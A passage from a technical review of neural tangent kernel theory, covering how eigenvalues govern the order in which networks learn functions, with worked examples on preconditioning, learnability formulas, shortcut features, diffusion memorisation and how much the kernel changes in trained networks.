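| 14 | 11,400 | 58 |

With s = 2, the network would learn frequency 14 about ten times as fast as frequency 4.

Yu and colleagues control for feature learning by proving that the residual stays close to the prediction from ΘP if the network is wide enough. The theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, fixed output weights and small initial weights. The required width grows with the cube of P's largest eigenvalue, and the permitted step size is inversely proportional to that eigenvalue. Strongly favouring high frequencies therefore requires wider networks and smaller steps.

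The same theorem covers a remedy for uneven data, which distort the eigenfunctions. Weighting each example by the inverse of the local data density makes the loss approximate an average over the sphere. The components are then approximately spherical harmonics again, and the network learns them in the usual order. This requires enough examples to approximate the integrals accurately, which is difficult in high dimensions. For images with 784 pixels, Yu and colleagues used an encoder and decoder to build a practical version of the Sobolev loss.

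### Dividing out the eigenvalues

Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies each step by a matrix that speeds up the slow directions. The most direct version divides each component's speed by its eigenvalue. Kalvankar tested this on the circle with the target

1 + 0.9 cos γ + 0.5 cos 2γ − 0.35 sin 3γ + 0.25 cos 7γ.

The preconditioner acts on a retained block of low frequencies that includes every frequency in the target. It projects the change given by the kernel onto the waves in this block, then divides each wave's coefficient by the eigenvalue predicted for that wave with n random points. The condition number measures how unequal the speeds are, and for a symmetric matrix it is the ratio of the largest speed to the smallest.

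| Random points n | Condition number before | Condition number after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 340.8 | 2.27 |
| 4,096 | 329.5 | 1.36 |
| 32,768 | 325.7 | 1.10 |

At n = 4,096, the waves in the block decayed at similar rates. The remaining differences came from random sampling, which slightly mixes the waves. A second preconditioner, which inverted the measured block instead of using predicted eigenvalues, removed these differences. Kalvankar also added frequencies 10 and 12, which lie outside the block, to the target. They stayed near their initial size because the projection is built to discard changes outside the block.

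Feature learning cannot explain these results, because the experiment used the fixed infinite-width kernel and trained no network. For the same reason, the experiment tests only whether the predicted eigenvalues describe training on random samples, not how a network would respond to the preconditioner.

*On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, published in January 2026, covers real networks. If J is the matrix of output gradients at the training inputs, the tangent kernel matrix is JJᵀ. The Gauss–Newton method multiplies the parameter gradient by the inverse of JᵀJ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as JJᵀ. These eigenvalues cancel, so their components train at the same rate. In practice the method ignores eigenvalues below a cutoff, and the corresponding components do not train. The damped version, Levenberg–Marquardt, avoids the cutoff. If its damping constant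 μ equals the smallest eigenvalue, the fastest component trains less than twice as fast as the slowest.

Preconditioning equalised the components' learning speeds in a small network until training left the kernel regime. The paper also studies grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it becomes accurate on new ones. One hypothesis is that the network stays in the kernel regime for a long time and generalises only after it starts to learn features. If so, preconditioning should shorten the delay by speeding up the slow components.

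The experiments varied the output scale, which Chizat and colleagues showed controls how lazy training is. On modular addition, a larger scale lengthened the delay under stochastic gradient descent but made little difference under Levenberg–Marquardt. This fits the hypothesis, although the evidence is mainly accuracy and loss curves.

The preconditioned networks were often less accurate on new examples. A small transformer reached 45% validation accuracy on modular addition with a generalised Gauss–Newton method and 100% with Adam. The paper's explanation is that preconditioning keeps networks close to the kernel regime. On MNIST, 2,000 steps of Levenberg–Marquardt followed by 20,000 steps of AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights, restored the lost accuracy. Preconditioning therefore seems to affect both learning speeds within the kernel regime and how much the network learns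 after leaving it, so its effect on final accuracy cannot be attributed to the eigenvalues alone.

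## Which functions come first on real data

On data such as photographs and sentences, the leading eigenfunctions of a network's kernel depend on the dataset. They are not simply waves or spherical harmonics, because the data are not spread evenly over a circle or a sphere.

A network without activation functions is a simple example. At infinite width its tangent kernel is K(x, x′) = x·x′, up to a constant factor. Suppose the inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and v is an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue γ. Averaging (x·x′)(v·x′) over x′ gives x·Σv = γ(v·x), so the projection v·x is an eigenfunction of the kernel with eigenvalue γ. These projections are the principal components of the data, and γ is the variance along v. The network therefore first learns how the target depends on the directions in which the inputs vary most. Frequency cannot explain this order, because all the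 eigenfunctions are linear and none oscillates more than another.

With images, "frequency" also has two meanings. An image has high spatial frequencies if it contains fine texture, while a function of images has a high frequency if its value changes rapidly as the image changes. A linear function that responds only to fine texture varies slowly in the second sense, yet the network above learns it late if texture accounts for little of the variance between images.

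### Principal modes and apparent frequency bias

Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, argue that networks first learn the dataset's principal modes, not low frequencies as such. In one case they describe, a network first learns frequencies near a particular value instead of the lowest ones. They take the width of a fully connected network to infinity, then its depth. At one critical choice of weight and bias variances, the tangent kernel becomes exactly proportional to the correlation between the network's outputs at two inputs, which still depends on how similar the inputs are. The similarities between inputs in the dataset then determine the order of learning. The result assumes a frozen kernel and bounded activation functions such as tanh and sine, which excludes ReLU.

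A simulated physics problem shows how training data can create a frequency bias. In *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) trained models to solve the Poisson equation −u″ = f on a grid. The input is the forcing f, the output is the solution u, and both are sums of sine waves with wavenumbers k. If the model is a single matrix, its error on wave k decays as exp(−σₖ²t) after training time t, where σₖ² is the variance of that wave in the training forcings. The model therefore learns all waves at the same speed when their variances are equal, but learns wave 10 at a ten-thousandth of the speed of wave 1 when the variances are k⁻⁴. The equation damps high wavenumbers in the solution, but this has no effect on the rates.

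In a fully connected network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, the error by contrast had nearly the same absolute size at every k beyond the lowest wavenumbers, and reached its final level at about the same time. The true solution shrinks as k grows, so the relative error still rose steeply with wavenumber. A plot of relative error would therefore look like spectral bias, although the network learned these waves at about the same time. When Ainslie and colleagues computed the kernel late in training, including the effect of the Adam optimiser, its eigenvectors looked like random mixtures of the sine waves.

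This objection does not affect the experiments in which Rahaman and colleagues gave all waves the same amplitude. It matters more for natural targets, whose high-frequency parts are usually small.

### How many examples each component needs

Much of the theory's testing on real data varies the number of examples instead of the training time. For kernel regression, Bordelon and colleagues derived a formula for the error in each component with methods from statistical physics. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, reached an equivalent formula by a simpler route. For n examples and a ridge penalty δ, let κ be the positive solution of

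Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = n.

On average over training sets, the fitted function then contains a fraction

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

of the target's component along eigenfunction i. Simon and colleagues call this fraction the learnability. As n grows, κ falls, and the model has learned more than half of a component once κ drops below its eigenvalue.

Without a ridge penalty, the eigenfunctions' learnabilities add up to n, the number of training examples. Simon and colleagues prove that this holds exactly for any kernel and any complete set of orthogonal functions, so no kernel can learn every function well. In their test on ten evenly spaced points on a circle, the total equalled n exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide trained networks.

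Take a kernel with three eigenfunctions, eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and no ridge penalty. Solving for κ gives these learnabilities:

| Examples | κ | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.342 | 75% | 23% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.029 | 97% | 77% | 25% |
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The formula for individual components is an approximation that works best when many components have similar eigenvalues. If 100 functions share each of the three eigenvalues, the first two rows apply to 100 and 200 examples and are much more reliable.

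The expected squared error on new inputs, including their label noise, is

[n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²)] · [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² · vᵢ² + s²],

where vᵢ is the target's coefficient along eigenfunction i and s² is the variance of the noise in the labels. The parts of the target that the model has not learned enter in the same way as noise, and the factor in front shows how much the model amplifies both. In the version with 100 functions per eigenvalue, suppose that the labels are exact and the target lies entirely in the group with λ = 1. Going from 100 to 200 examples reduces the error from 17% of the target's variance to 0.4%. If the target lies in the group with λ = 0.01, the error rises from 240% to 283%, so the model does worse than one that always predicts zero.

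The same eigenvalues also determine how quickly each component is learned during training, but progress over time differs from progress with more examples. With unlimited data, by the time gradient descent has learned 97% of the component with λ = 1, it has learned 30% of the one with λ = 0.1 and 3.5% of the one with λ = 0.01. With two examples, the learnabilities of the same three components are 97%, 77% and 25%. When examples are limited, raising one eigenvalue also lowers the learnability of the other components, whereas it does not slow their learning over time. With one example, raising the smallest eigenvalue from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the other two learnabilities from 75% to 67% and from 23% to 17%. Correctly predicting how error changes with dataset size therefore does not test the predicted exponential decay over training time.

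In practice, training time and the number of examples both limit what a network learns. Simon and colleagues use the interaction between these limits to explain the "deep bootstrap", the observation that a network trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset at first improves almost as fast as one that receives fresh examples at every step. Training time limits what the network has learned early on, and the number of examples limits it later.

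Bordelon and colleagues report that their formula closely fits experiments on MNIST. But to make such a prediction, researchers need the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, which they usually get by computing a large kernel matrix and diagonalising it numerically. The resulting numbers do not show what the leading functions of an image are.

### Polynomials in the principal components

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, propose an explicit answer. Let γᵢ be the variance of the data along principal component i, and zᵢ the value of that component after rescaling it to variance 1. Their approximate eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials in the zᵢ. Hermite polynomials are orthogonal under the normal distribution, and the first few are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. A product with degree αᵢ in component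 i and total degree ℓ has the eigenvalue

λ = c_ℓ · γ₁^α₁ · γ₂^α₂ · …

The numbers c_ℓ are the kernel's coefficients when it is written as Σ (c_ℓ/ℓ!) · (x·x′)^ℓ on a sphere whose radius is the typical length of an input. So the data enter only through their covariance matrix.

The kernel exp(x·x′) has c_ℓ = 1 for every ℓ. With two principal components of variance 0.1 and 0.005, the formula gives this order:

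| Function | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| Linear in component 1 | 0.1 |
| Quadratic in component 1 | 0.01 |
| Linear in component 2 | 0.005 |
| Cubic in component 1 | 0.001 |
| Product of components 1 and 2 | 0.0005 |

The model learns a curved function of the high-variance component before a linear function of the low-variance one. The order would depend on degree alone, as it does on a sphere, only if all the variances were equal.

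The polynomials arise because each term in the kernel's expansion is much smaller than the one before. The constant term dominates, so the leading eigenfunction is nearly constant. The linear term contributes the principal components. The quadratic term contributes z² − 1, which is z² minus its constant part, because eigenfunctions must be orthogonal. For data spread evenly over an interval, the same steps would give Legendre polynomials instead.

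Karkada and colleagues prove the formula for normally distributed data in two limits, a very wide Gaussian kernel and a kernel whose coefficients c_ℓ fall very quickly. For photographs, the formula is a conjecture, which they test. The predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions agreed well with those computed numerically for a Gaussian kernel on CIFAR-5m, a set of over five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. They also agreed for a Laplace kernel on SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street, and for a ReLU tangent kernel on small ImageNet photographs.

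Karkada and colleagues also predicted learning curves from the same ingredients. They used 80,000 labelled images to estimate the target's coefficients on 30,000 polynomials, then put these coefficients into the formula of Simon and colleagues. The predictions matched the measured error of kernel regression on tasks such as telling vehicles from animals. When the researchers assumed the data varied equally in all directions, the predictions were badly wrong, so the unequal variances matter. Because the method needs a large labelled dataset, it is more useful for explaining a learning curve than for forecasting one before collecting the data.

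The formula fails in three situations:

- *Narrow kernels.* If the kernel falls off over distances shorter than the spread of the data, the higher terms no longer shrink, and the predicted order breaks down.
- *Few effective dimensions.* Because of the corner in the Laplace and ReLU kernels, the formula works for them only if all inputs have nearly the same length. This requires variance in many directions. Karkada and colleagues measure the number of directions by (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ² and find that about 20 is usually enough for the Laplace kernel.
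- *Data far from a normal distribution.* With a Gaussian kernel and 8,000 examples from each dataset, agreement was best on CIFAR-10, worse on SVHN and MNIST, and worst on a table of mushroom characteristics, where only the rough trend survived.

The test closest to a neural network, which uses the ReLU tangent kernel, also involved the most preparation. Karkada and colleagues partly equalised the variances of the images, scaled every image to length 1 and made the bias variance three times the weight variance. Even then, the kernel's coefficients c_ℓ eventually grow so fast that the predicted eigenvalues rise with degree, so the series has to be cut off, usually after 5 to 10 terms.

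### Does the order hold for trained networks?

Agreement for kernel regression may not carry over to a trained network, because the network's kernel can change. Karkada and colleagues therefore trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 units, scaled so that the hidden layers learn features. Each network was trained to fit a single Hermite polynomial, using fresh inputs at every step that were either normally distributed data or CIFAR-5m images. They measured how long the squared error took to fall to 0.1.

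The networks learned the polynomials in the predicted order, but not in the predicted times. Learning time scaled with the eigenvalue λ as λ^(−1/2), whereas a fixed kernel gives λ^(−1). A polynomial with a hundredth of the eigenvalue therefore took about 10 times as long to learn, rather than 100 times. Rescaling the output to push the networks into the kernel regime returned the exponent to −1, while pushing them towards stronger feature learning gave about −0.4. Changing the width, depth, learning rate, batch size or data covariance had no notable effect on the exponent of −1/2.

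This is good evidence that the initial kernel can still predict the order in which a network learns functions after it has stopped describing how fast the network learns them. But each network learned only one polynomial. A natural target mixes thousands of polynomials, and the features a network builds while learning one could help it learn another faster.

### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

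The eigenfunctions depend on the inputs but not on the labels. A property that separates the inputs into large groups can therefore have a large eigenvalue even if it predicts the right answer poorly. If it matches the training labels, the network learns it early. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses this to explain shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that works only on its training data.

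Their theory covers networks without activation functions and inputs that form clusters. Suppose that 95% of the examples lie in two clusters centred at +1 and −1 on a shortcut axis, and 5% lie in two clusters centred at +1 and −1 on a second axis, which carries the useful property. The label is the sign of the cluster's centre, and each cluster has variance 0.1 along both axes. The eigenvalue of each axis is its share of the examples plus the variance, which gives 1.05 for the shortcut and 0.15 for the useful property, so the network learns the shortcut seven times as fast.

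More training does not remove the imbalance. The linear function with the smallest squared error weights each axis by its share of the examples divided by its eigenvalue, which gives 0.90 for the shortcut and 0.33 for the useful property. For a new input at −1 on the shortcut axis and +1 on the useful one, the output is −0.57, which has the wrong sign. If the clusters had a variance of 0.001, the weights would be 0.999 and 0.98, and the two cues would almost cancel. The shortcut therefore keeps a much larger weight because of the spread within the clusters as well as their sizes. This calculation is for the best linear function, so it does not depend on the kernel regime.

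Lim and colleagues also looked at small convolutional ReLU networks. In one dataset, 95% of the handwritten digits from 0 to 4 had a small patch in the corner, compared with 5% of the digits from 5 to 9. Maps of the pixels that most affected each feature showed that the features with the largest eigenvalues relied on the patch. On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, mostly in their usual surroundings, the features with the largest eigenvalues relied on the background. For ResNet-18, a deeper network, they report that shortcut labels aligned more closely with the leading eigenfunctions than the true labels did, although the shortcut labels predicted the answer less well.

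The maps are only qualitative evidence, and the theory addresses shortcuts that come from unequal group sizes. It does show why learning simple functions first is not always desirable, because the simplest function available to the kernel can be the wrong one, such as one that classifies photographs by their background.

### Diffusion models that generalise before they memorise

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It learns to do this by estimating the noise added to training images. The function that minimises the training loss on a finite dataset would only reproduce the training images, yet the models first learn to generate new ones and start copying much later. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, trace the delay to a gap in the spectrum of the tangent kernel matrix.

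The gap appears because training uses every image many times, each time with different noise. With n images of d pixels and m noisy copies of each, the nm training inputs form n clusters. For n much larger than d, Urfin and colleagues prove that the kernel matrix has two separated groups of d eigenvalues each:

- The large eigenvalues are of order nm/d. Their eigenvectors are projections of the noisy images onto the principal components of the data, and the components with the most variance come first.
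- The small eigenvalues are of order m. Their eigenvectors follow the noise added to particular images, and they are absent if each image appears only once.

In their units, a component with eigenvalue λ takes a time of order nm/(dλ) to learn. The model therefore learns the general structure in a time that does not grow with the dataset, and memorises the training images after a time of order n/d. With 1,000 pixels and 100,000 images, memorisation takes about 100 times as long as learning the general structure, up to constant factors. Adding images leaves more time to stop training before the model memorises them.

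The theorem assumes a single noise level and a fixed, smooth kernel that depends only on the inner product of the inputs. Urfin and colleagues also report the two groups of eigenvalues in U-Nets, the convolutional networks common in image generation. They trained these networks on photographs of faces, well beyond the kernel regime. Penalising the small eigenvalues suppressed memorisation. This is stronger evidence than the spectrum alone because it links memorisation to the corresponding eigenvectors.

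### In-context learning with a fixed kernel

Large language models can work out a task from a few examples in their input, an ability called in-context learning. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) shows that kernel regression, whose features never change, can do a simple version without the specialised circuits that training is commonly thought to build for it.

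Each input contains L pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = β·xᵢ plus noise, followed by a new x for which the model must predict β·x. The vector β is the task, and the training data contain only T different tasks. The best strategy on the training data is to work out which of the T tasks produced the pairs. That strategy fails on a new task, where it is best to fit β to the pairs by ridge regression.

As the number of training inputs grows, kernel regression passes through three phases. It first learns the average training task, which is a linear function of the new x. It then learns a degree-three approximation to ridge regression. This roughly estimates β by adding up the products yᵢxᵢ and multiplies the result by the new x, so each term contains three input values. Finally, it learns functions of higher degree that pull the prediction towards the nearest training task. The error on training tasks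 falls throughout, but the error on new tasks falls and then rises again. With 5-dimensional tasks, 7 pairs and 16 training tasks, the measured errors followed the theory closely up to 50,000 training inputs. Memorisation is not complete within that range, and the theoretical curves for it extend to 10¹² inputs.

Turnbull and Simon use this to explain why in-context learning can appear and later vanish while a transformer trains. Their explanation applies a result about the number of examples to training time. This is plausible when every training step uses fresh examples, because the number of examples then grows with training time, but the kernel calculation does not establish it. Their transformer experiments provide some independent support. The theory attributes memorisation to statistics of the training tasks beyond the mean and covariance, and removing these higher-order statistics,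 with the number of tasks unchanged, substantially delayed memorisation in transformers too.

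## How much the tangent kernel changes in trained networks

The exponential decay of each component depends on the tangent kernel staying constant throughout training. Researchers can check whether it does in a network of ordinary width by computing the empirical tangent kernel at several points in training. The kernel often changes a lot early on and more slowly later.

How a change in the kernel affects the order of learning depends on which part of the kernel changes. If only its overall size changes, learning speeds up or slows down by the same factor for every component. If the ratios between the eigenvalues change, so do the relative learning times. If the eigenvectors rotate, the components themselves change.

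### Ways to measure the change

The simplest measure is the relative change in norm, ‖Θₜ − Θ₀‖/‖Θ₀‖. Here Θₜ is the kernel matrix at time t, and the norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The measure equals 1 if every entry doubles, even though doubling has no effect on the order. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, remove the effect of size by using the kernel distance

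S = 1 − Tr(ΘₛΘₜ)/(‖Θₛ‖ · ‖Θₜ‖),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers, so S is zero if one kernel is a multiple of the other.

Learning times can change a lot even when the kernel distance is small. In the two-input example from the background section, the eigenvalues were 1 and 0.01. If the smaller one rises to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the slow component learns ten times as fast, but the kernel distance is only 0.004 because the large eigenvalue dominates it. If the original two eigenvalues swapped places instead, the distance would be 0.98.

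The total distance can also be much larger than the sum of many small ones. A distance of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 8.1°, so ten such turns in the same direction make 81°, which is a distance of 0.85.

The alignment of the kernel with the target is

y·Θy/(‖Θ‖ · ‖y‖²),

where y lists the labels. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the label vector is itself an eigenvector and all other eigenvalues are zero. In the two-input example, with labels 3 and 1, it is 0.80. High alignment means that most of the target lies along fast components, but it does not show which part of the target the network learns first.

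On the circle, cos kγ and sin kγ have the same eigenvalue, so any linear combination of them is also an eigenfunction. Measuring rotation therefore requires comparing planes instead of single eigenvectors. Kalvankar takes the two eigenvectors of a network's kernel that lie closest to the frequency-k plane, which is spanned by cos kγ and sin kγ, and computes the two principal angles between that plane and the one the eigenvectors span. The root mean square of the cosines of these angles is 1 if the planes coincide. A separate quantity, the spectral strength, measures how strongly the kernel acts on average within the frequency-k plane. It equals the eigenvalue if that plane is exactly an eigenspace.

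### Fast change, then slow drift

Fort and colleagues mainly studied ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They measured the kernel's velocity, the kernel distance over an interval of 0.4 epochs divided by that interval. The velocity dropped steeply in the first two or three epochs, then settled at a low value above zero. A run with a constant step size showed the same pattern, so the slowdown did not require the step-size reduction that the standard schedule makes partway through training. Other residual networks and a simple convolutional network gave similar results.

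Fort and colleagues trained two copies of a partly trained network on different random batches. If they made the copies very early, the copies ended up in separate regions of low error, and a network with weights halfway between them did much worse than either. If they made the copies after two to five epochs, this error barrier had almost disappeared. The kernel's velocity fell over about the same period, ending the fast phase.

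Fort and colleagues tested how useful the kernel had become by a given epoch. They trained the full network up to that epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation around the current weights, and continued training, which is equivalent to learning with that epoch's kernel held fixed. Linearising after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the test error from linearising at initialisation. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs gave essentially the same test error as training the network normally for all 200 epochs. These are best-case figures for the linearised networks, because the researchers chose each stopping time by its test error.

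Large training steps do not fully explain why the linear approximation fails early in training. In another comparison, Fort and colleagues switched to very small steps partway through training instead of linearising the network. The full network still had a lower error than the linearised one if they switched in the first few epochs, but the two were about equally accurate if they switched later. A fixed kernel therefore describes small-step training accurately only after the early phase.

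This experiment shows that the kernel at initialisation poorly predicts the network's final accuracy, and that most of the improvement in the kernel happens when the network has seen each image only a few times. Because the experiment compares error rates, it does not show which functions the networks learned first. Two models can reach the same test error while learning functions in different orders.

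Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared networks with their kernels as the number of training examples n grew. Test error often falls roughly as n^(−a). They found realistic settings in which the exponent a was significantly larger for the network than for its infinite-width kernel or its empirical kernel at initialisation. Computing the kernel after training on a fixed number of examples did not close this gap. The difference matters more as datasets grow. With exponents of 0.3 and 0.2, for example, a thousandfold increase in data would divide the error by about eight for the network and about four for the kernel.

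Vyas and colleagues also reported that the kernel keeps changing through most of training, contrary to the earlier suggestion by Fort and colleagues that it stabilises after a few epochs. The disagreement seems to be mostly about the word "stabilises". In the experiments by Vyas and colleagues, the kernel's rate of change became stable, but the kernel kept changing and its performance kept improving for tens of epochs.

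### A frozen and an evolving kernel on the circle

Image classifiers have no known list of frequencies to follow, so these measurements cannot show how kernel change affects the order of learning. Kalvankar's 2026 experiment can, because it uses inputs on the circle. The network is the one from Kalvankar's frozen-kernel theorem, and the target is

1 + 0.9 cos γ − 0.8 sin 2γ + 0.7 cos 3γ + 0.6 cos 4γ − 0.5 sin 5γ − 0.4 sin 6γ.

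Kalvankar compared two kinds of training at widths of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. One keeps the network's kernel frozen at its initial value, as in the theorem, and the other lets it evolve as it does in ordinary training.

Wider networks reduced the loss faster when the kernel was frozen, but width made much less difference when the kernel evolved. The final loss with an evolving kernel was clearly lower than with a frozen one at widths 128 and 256, slightly lower at 512, and higher at 1,024. The low-frequency part of the kernel changed much more at widths 128 and 256 than at the two larger widths, as the theory of wide networks predicts.

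Letting the kernel evolve largely preserved the order in which the network learned frequencies. Early in training, errors at lower frequencies decayed before those at higher ones with both the frozen and the evolving kernel. The evolving kernel changed the relative speeds, and at widths 128 and 256 it left smaller final errors in the constant component and in frequencies 1 to 4. At width 1,024, the frozen kernel left smaller errors in frequencies 3 to 6.

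Kalvankar found no improvement in how closely the evolving kernel's eigenvectors matched the waves, though such an improvement could help. The eigenvectors for the constant and frequency 1 stayed close to their waves, and those for frequency 2 stayed fairly close. The eigenvectors for several higher frequencies lost alignment early in training and recovered only partly. At width 256, the largest rotations were at frequencies 5 and 6.

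That loss of alignment may affect the learning order less than it appears to. In the infinite-width kernel, the eigenvalues for frequencies 5 and 6 are 0.0041 and 0.0032, so close that even a tiny change in the kernel can mix their eigenvectors. With a fixed kernel, their errors would fall to 5% at about t = 740 and t = 930. Because these times are similar, mixing the two components hardly changes when the network learns either one. Mixing frequency 6 with the constant, whose eigenvalue is 0.55, would change the learning times far more.

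The kernel's strength at the lowest frequencies did grow during training. At width 128, it increased by a large factor for the constant function and frequency 1, and by less for frequency 2. The effect also appeared at width 256, but was weaker at 512 and much smaller at 1,024. Higher frequencies showed no comparable increase. Training therefore seems to reinforce the initial kernel's bias towards low frequencies.

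The original target has its largest amplitudes at low frequencies, which might have caused this. Kalvankar therefore repeated the experiment with two other targets, one whose waves all had equal amplitudes and one whose amplitudes increased with frequency. The average strength over the low-frequency part of the kernel rose for all three targets. It rose most for the target with equal amplitudes and least for the original, so large low-frequency amplitudes are not needed to produce the effect.

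Kalvankar suggests that the cause is the way the input enters the network. Before the ReLU, each hidden unit computes w·x + b, which on the circle is ‖w‖ · cos(γ − ψ) + b, where ψ is the direction of w. This contains only a constant and a wave of frequency 1, and the ReLU adds the higher frequencies. Small changes to the weights may therefore strengthen those first two components most easily. Training on a target that lacks both components would test this explanation. If the strength still grew at those two frequencies, the input would be the likely cause. If it grew at the lowest frequency present in the target, gradient descent would instead be amplifying the components that still had large errors.

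It is less clear that this added strength explains the lower final loss, and Kalvankar describes the link as a correlation. At infinite width, the error at frequency 1 would fall to 5% by about t = 9 without any strengthening, while the error at frequency 3 would take until about t = 270. Most of the loss late in training should therefore come from higher frequencies, so learning the constant and frequency 1 faster would do little to reduce it directly. A small increase in strength at higher frequencies could matter more. For example, raising the strength of frequency 3 from 0.011 to 0.022, a tiny change compared with the constant's strength, would double its learning speed.

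### Fits to particle-physics data

The tangent kernel also changes quickly and then stays nearly constant in an application from particle physics. Parton distribution functions describe how a proton's momentum is shared among the quarks and gluons inside it. They can't be measured directly, so the NNPDF collaboration uses neural networks to infer them from collision data. Its standard network is tiny, with two hidden layers of 25 and 20 tanh units. Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2025), in *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties*, tracked the tangent kernel in a simplified version of these fits, with a single combination of quark types and plain gradient descent.

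At initialisation, only a few of the kernel's eigenvalues were significantly different from zero, so the network could at first learn only a few components of the unknown function. Early in training, the large eigenvalues remained the largest, but many that had been small or zero grew, which let the network learn components that it practically could not learn before. The kernel then became approximately constant.

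From then on, the linear theory applies, and the output has the form

fₜ = U(t) · f₀ + V(t) · Y,

where f₀ is the output at the start, Y lists the measurements, and the matrices U(t) and V(t) depend on the kernel. The formula separates the influence of the starting function from that of the data. It is useful in this field because physicists estimate their uncertainty by training many networks from different random starts on slightly different versions of the data. With the formula, Chiefa and colleagues can calculate how the spread of the networks' outputs changes during training.

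The infinite-width theorems cannot explain a nearly constant kernel in such a small network. They also concern the kernel at initialisation, whereas this kernel became constant after training had already shaped it. The kernel also changed in a different direction than in Kalvankar's experiment. On the circle, training mainly strengthened components that were already fast, while in the physics fits it made some of the slow ones learnable. The activation functions, inputs and data differed, so there is no reason to expect the same result, but the comparison shows that kernel change does not always strengthen spectral bias.

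### The kernel at the end of training

In their work on the Poisson equation, Ainslie and colleagues measured the kernel only during the last steps of training, without assuming that it had stayed constant before. They used the kernel that governs Adam's updates. For two training examples μ and ν, its entry is proportional to

J_ν · Π · J_μᵀ,

where J_μ contains the gradients of the outputs for example μ, and Π is a diagonal matrix of the step sizes that Adam gives to the parameters. If Π is the identity, this is the ordinary tangent kernel. The calculation leaves out Adam's momentum, which Ainslie and colleagues found to be a valid simplification for the slow components.

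In every model that failed to learn the equation fully, the remaining error lay along eigenvectors of the trained network's kernel that had small eigenvalues. The kernel theory predicts the same pattern for the initial kernel. Small eigenvalues had three causes. Some waves had low variance in the training data. Some models left certain waves out of their representation, which gives eigenvalues of exactly zero. In nonlinear networks, the training examples also affected one another through the shared parameters.

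The two-input example shows how this interaction creates a slow component. If the off-diagonal entries of its kernel matrix were set to zero, both eigenvalues would be 0.505 and the slow component would disappear. Ainslie and colleagues found that removing the interaction between examples also eliminated the slow directions in their fully connected GELU network. An analysis that treats each example separately would therefore miss the source of the remaining error.

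These results help explain where a trained network is still wrong. They are weaker evidence about the order in which it learned everything else, because the kernel may have been different earlier in training.

### Kernels of language models

A pre-trained language model starts a new task with a kernel that already reflects its earlier training. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) tested whether that kernel stays useful during fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset for one task. They extended the tangent kernel to the Adam optimizer. In experiments on 14 language tasks, fine-tuning often behaved like kernel learning when they presented the task as predicting a missing word, such as the last word of "It was ___" after a film review.

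This fits Chizat and colleagues' criterion for lazy training, in which a smaller initial error makes training lazier. A model that has learned to predict missing words already comes close to solving a task presented in that form, so its weights need to change only slightly. As with late linearisation in the image classifiers, earlier training changes the kernel, which then works when held fixed. The theory of random networks does not predict what that kernel will be.

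Jennifer Lin has used a trained network's kernel to look for the features the network has learned. *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK* starts from what it calls the empirical NTK hypothesis, that kernel regression with the kernel from the end of training can approximate the trained network's function. Researchers have checked this in some cases but do not know in general when it holds.

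The clearest results come from modular addition, where the network must output the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. Trained networks solve this task with Fourier features, which are waves such as cos(2πka/p) for a few frequencies k. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, reports evidence that the kernel's eigenvectors can reveal such features. In a fully connected network with one hidden layer and in a one-layer transformer, the leading eigenspaces aligned with the Fourier features that each network used. The transformer's frequencies varied with the random seed. Lin also reports that the alignment changed during training, and that the leading eigenspaces of Gemma-3-270M, a small pre-trained language model, aligned with interpretable features.

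The infinite-width kernel is the same for every random start, so it cannot be used to predict frequencies that depend on the seed. In a fully connected network that receives each number as a separate symbol, relabelling the symbols also leaves the kernel unchanged. All the waves that depend only on *a* therefore have the same eigenvalue, and the kernel gives no frequency an advantage. The preference for particular frequencies must come from the random start, from training or from both.

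Lin then tried to explain the result with mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces many interacting parts with their average effect. Lin wanted to know whether two observations from modular arithmetic hold more widely: a gap opens in the kernel's spectrum after the network has learned the features, and the eigenvectors rotate towards those features during learning. Lin reviewed an earlier equilibrium analysis and analysed the training dynamics for the first time in this work. In November 2026, Lin announced in *Progress Report* (2026) that the programme was no longer a priority. The idea that the kernel's eigenvectors are a general tool for finding features therefore remains a conjecture, supported mainly by one type of task.

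### Can a changing kernel still explain the order?

A defender of the kernel explanation can point out that dr/dt = −(1/n) · Θₜr holds exactly at every moment, even if Θₜ changes. If the eigenvectors stay the same and only the eigenvalues move, the error in component i at time t is its initial error multiplied by

exp(−∫ λᵢ(s) ds), with s running from 0 to t.

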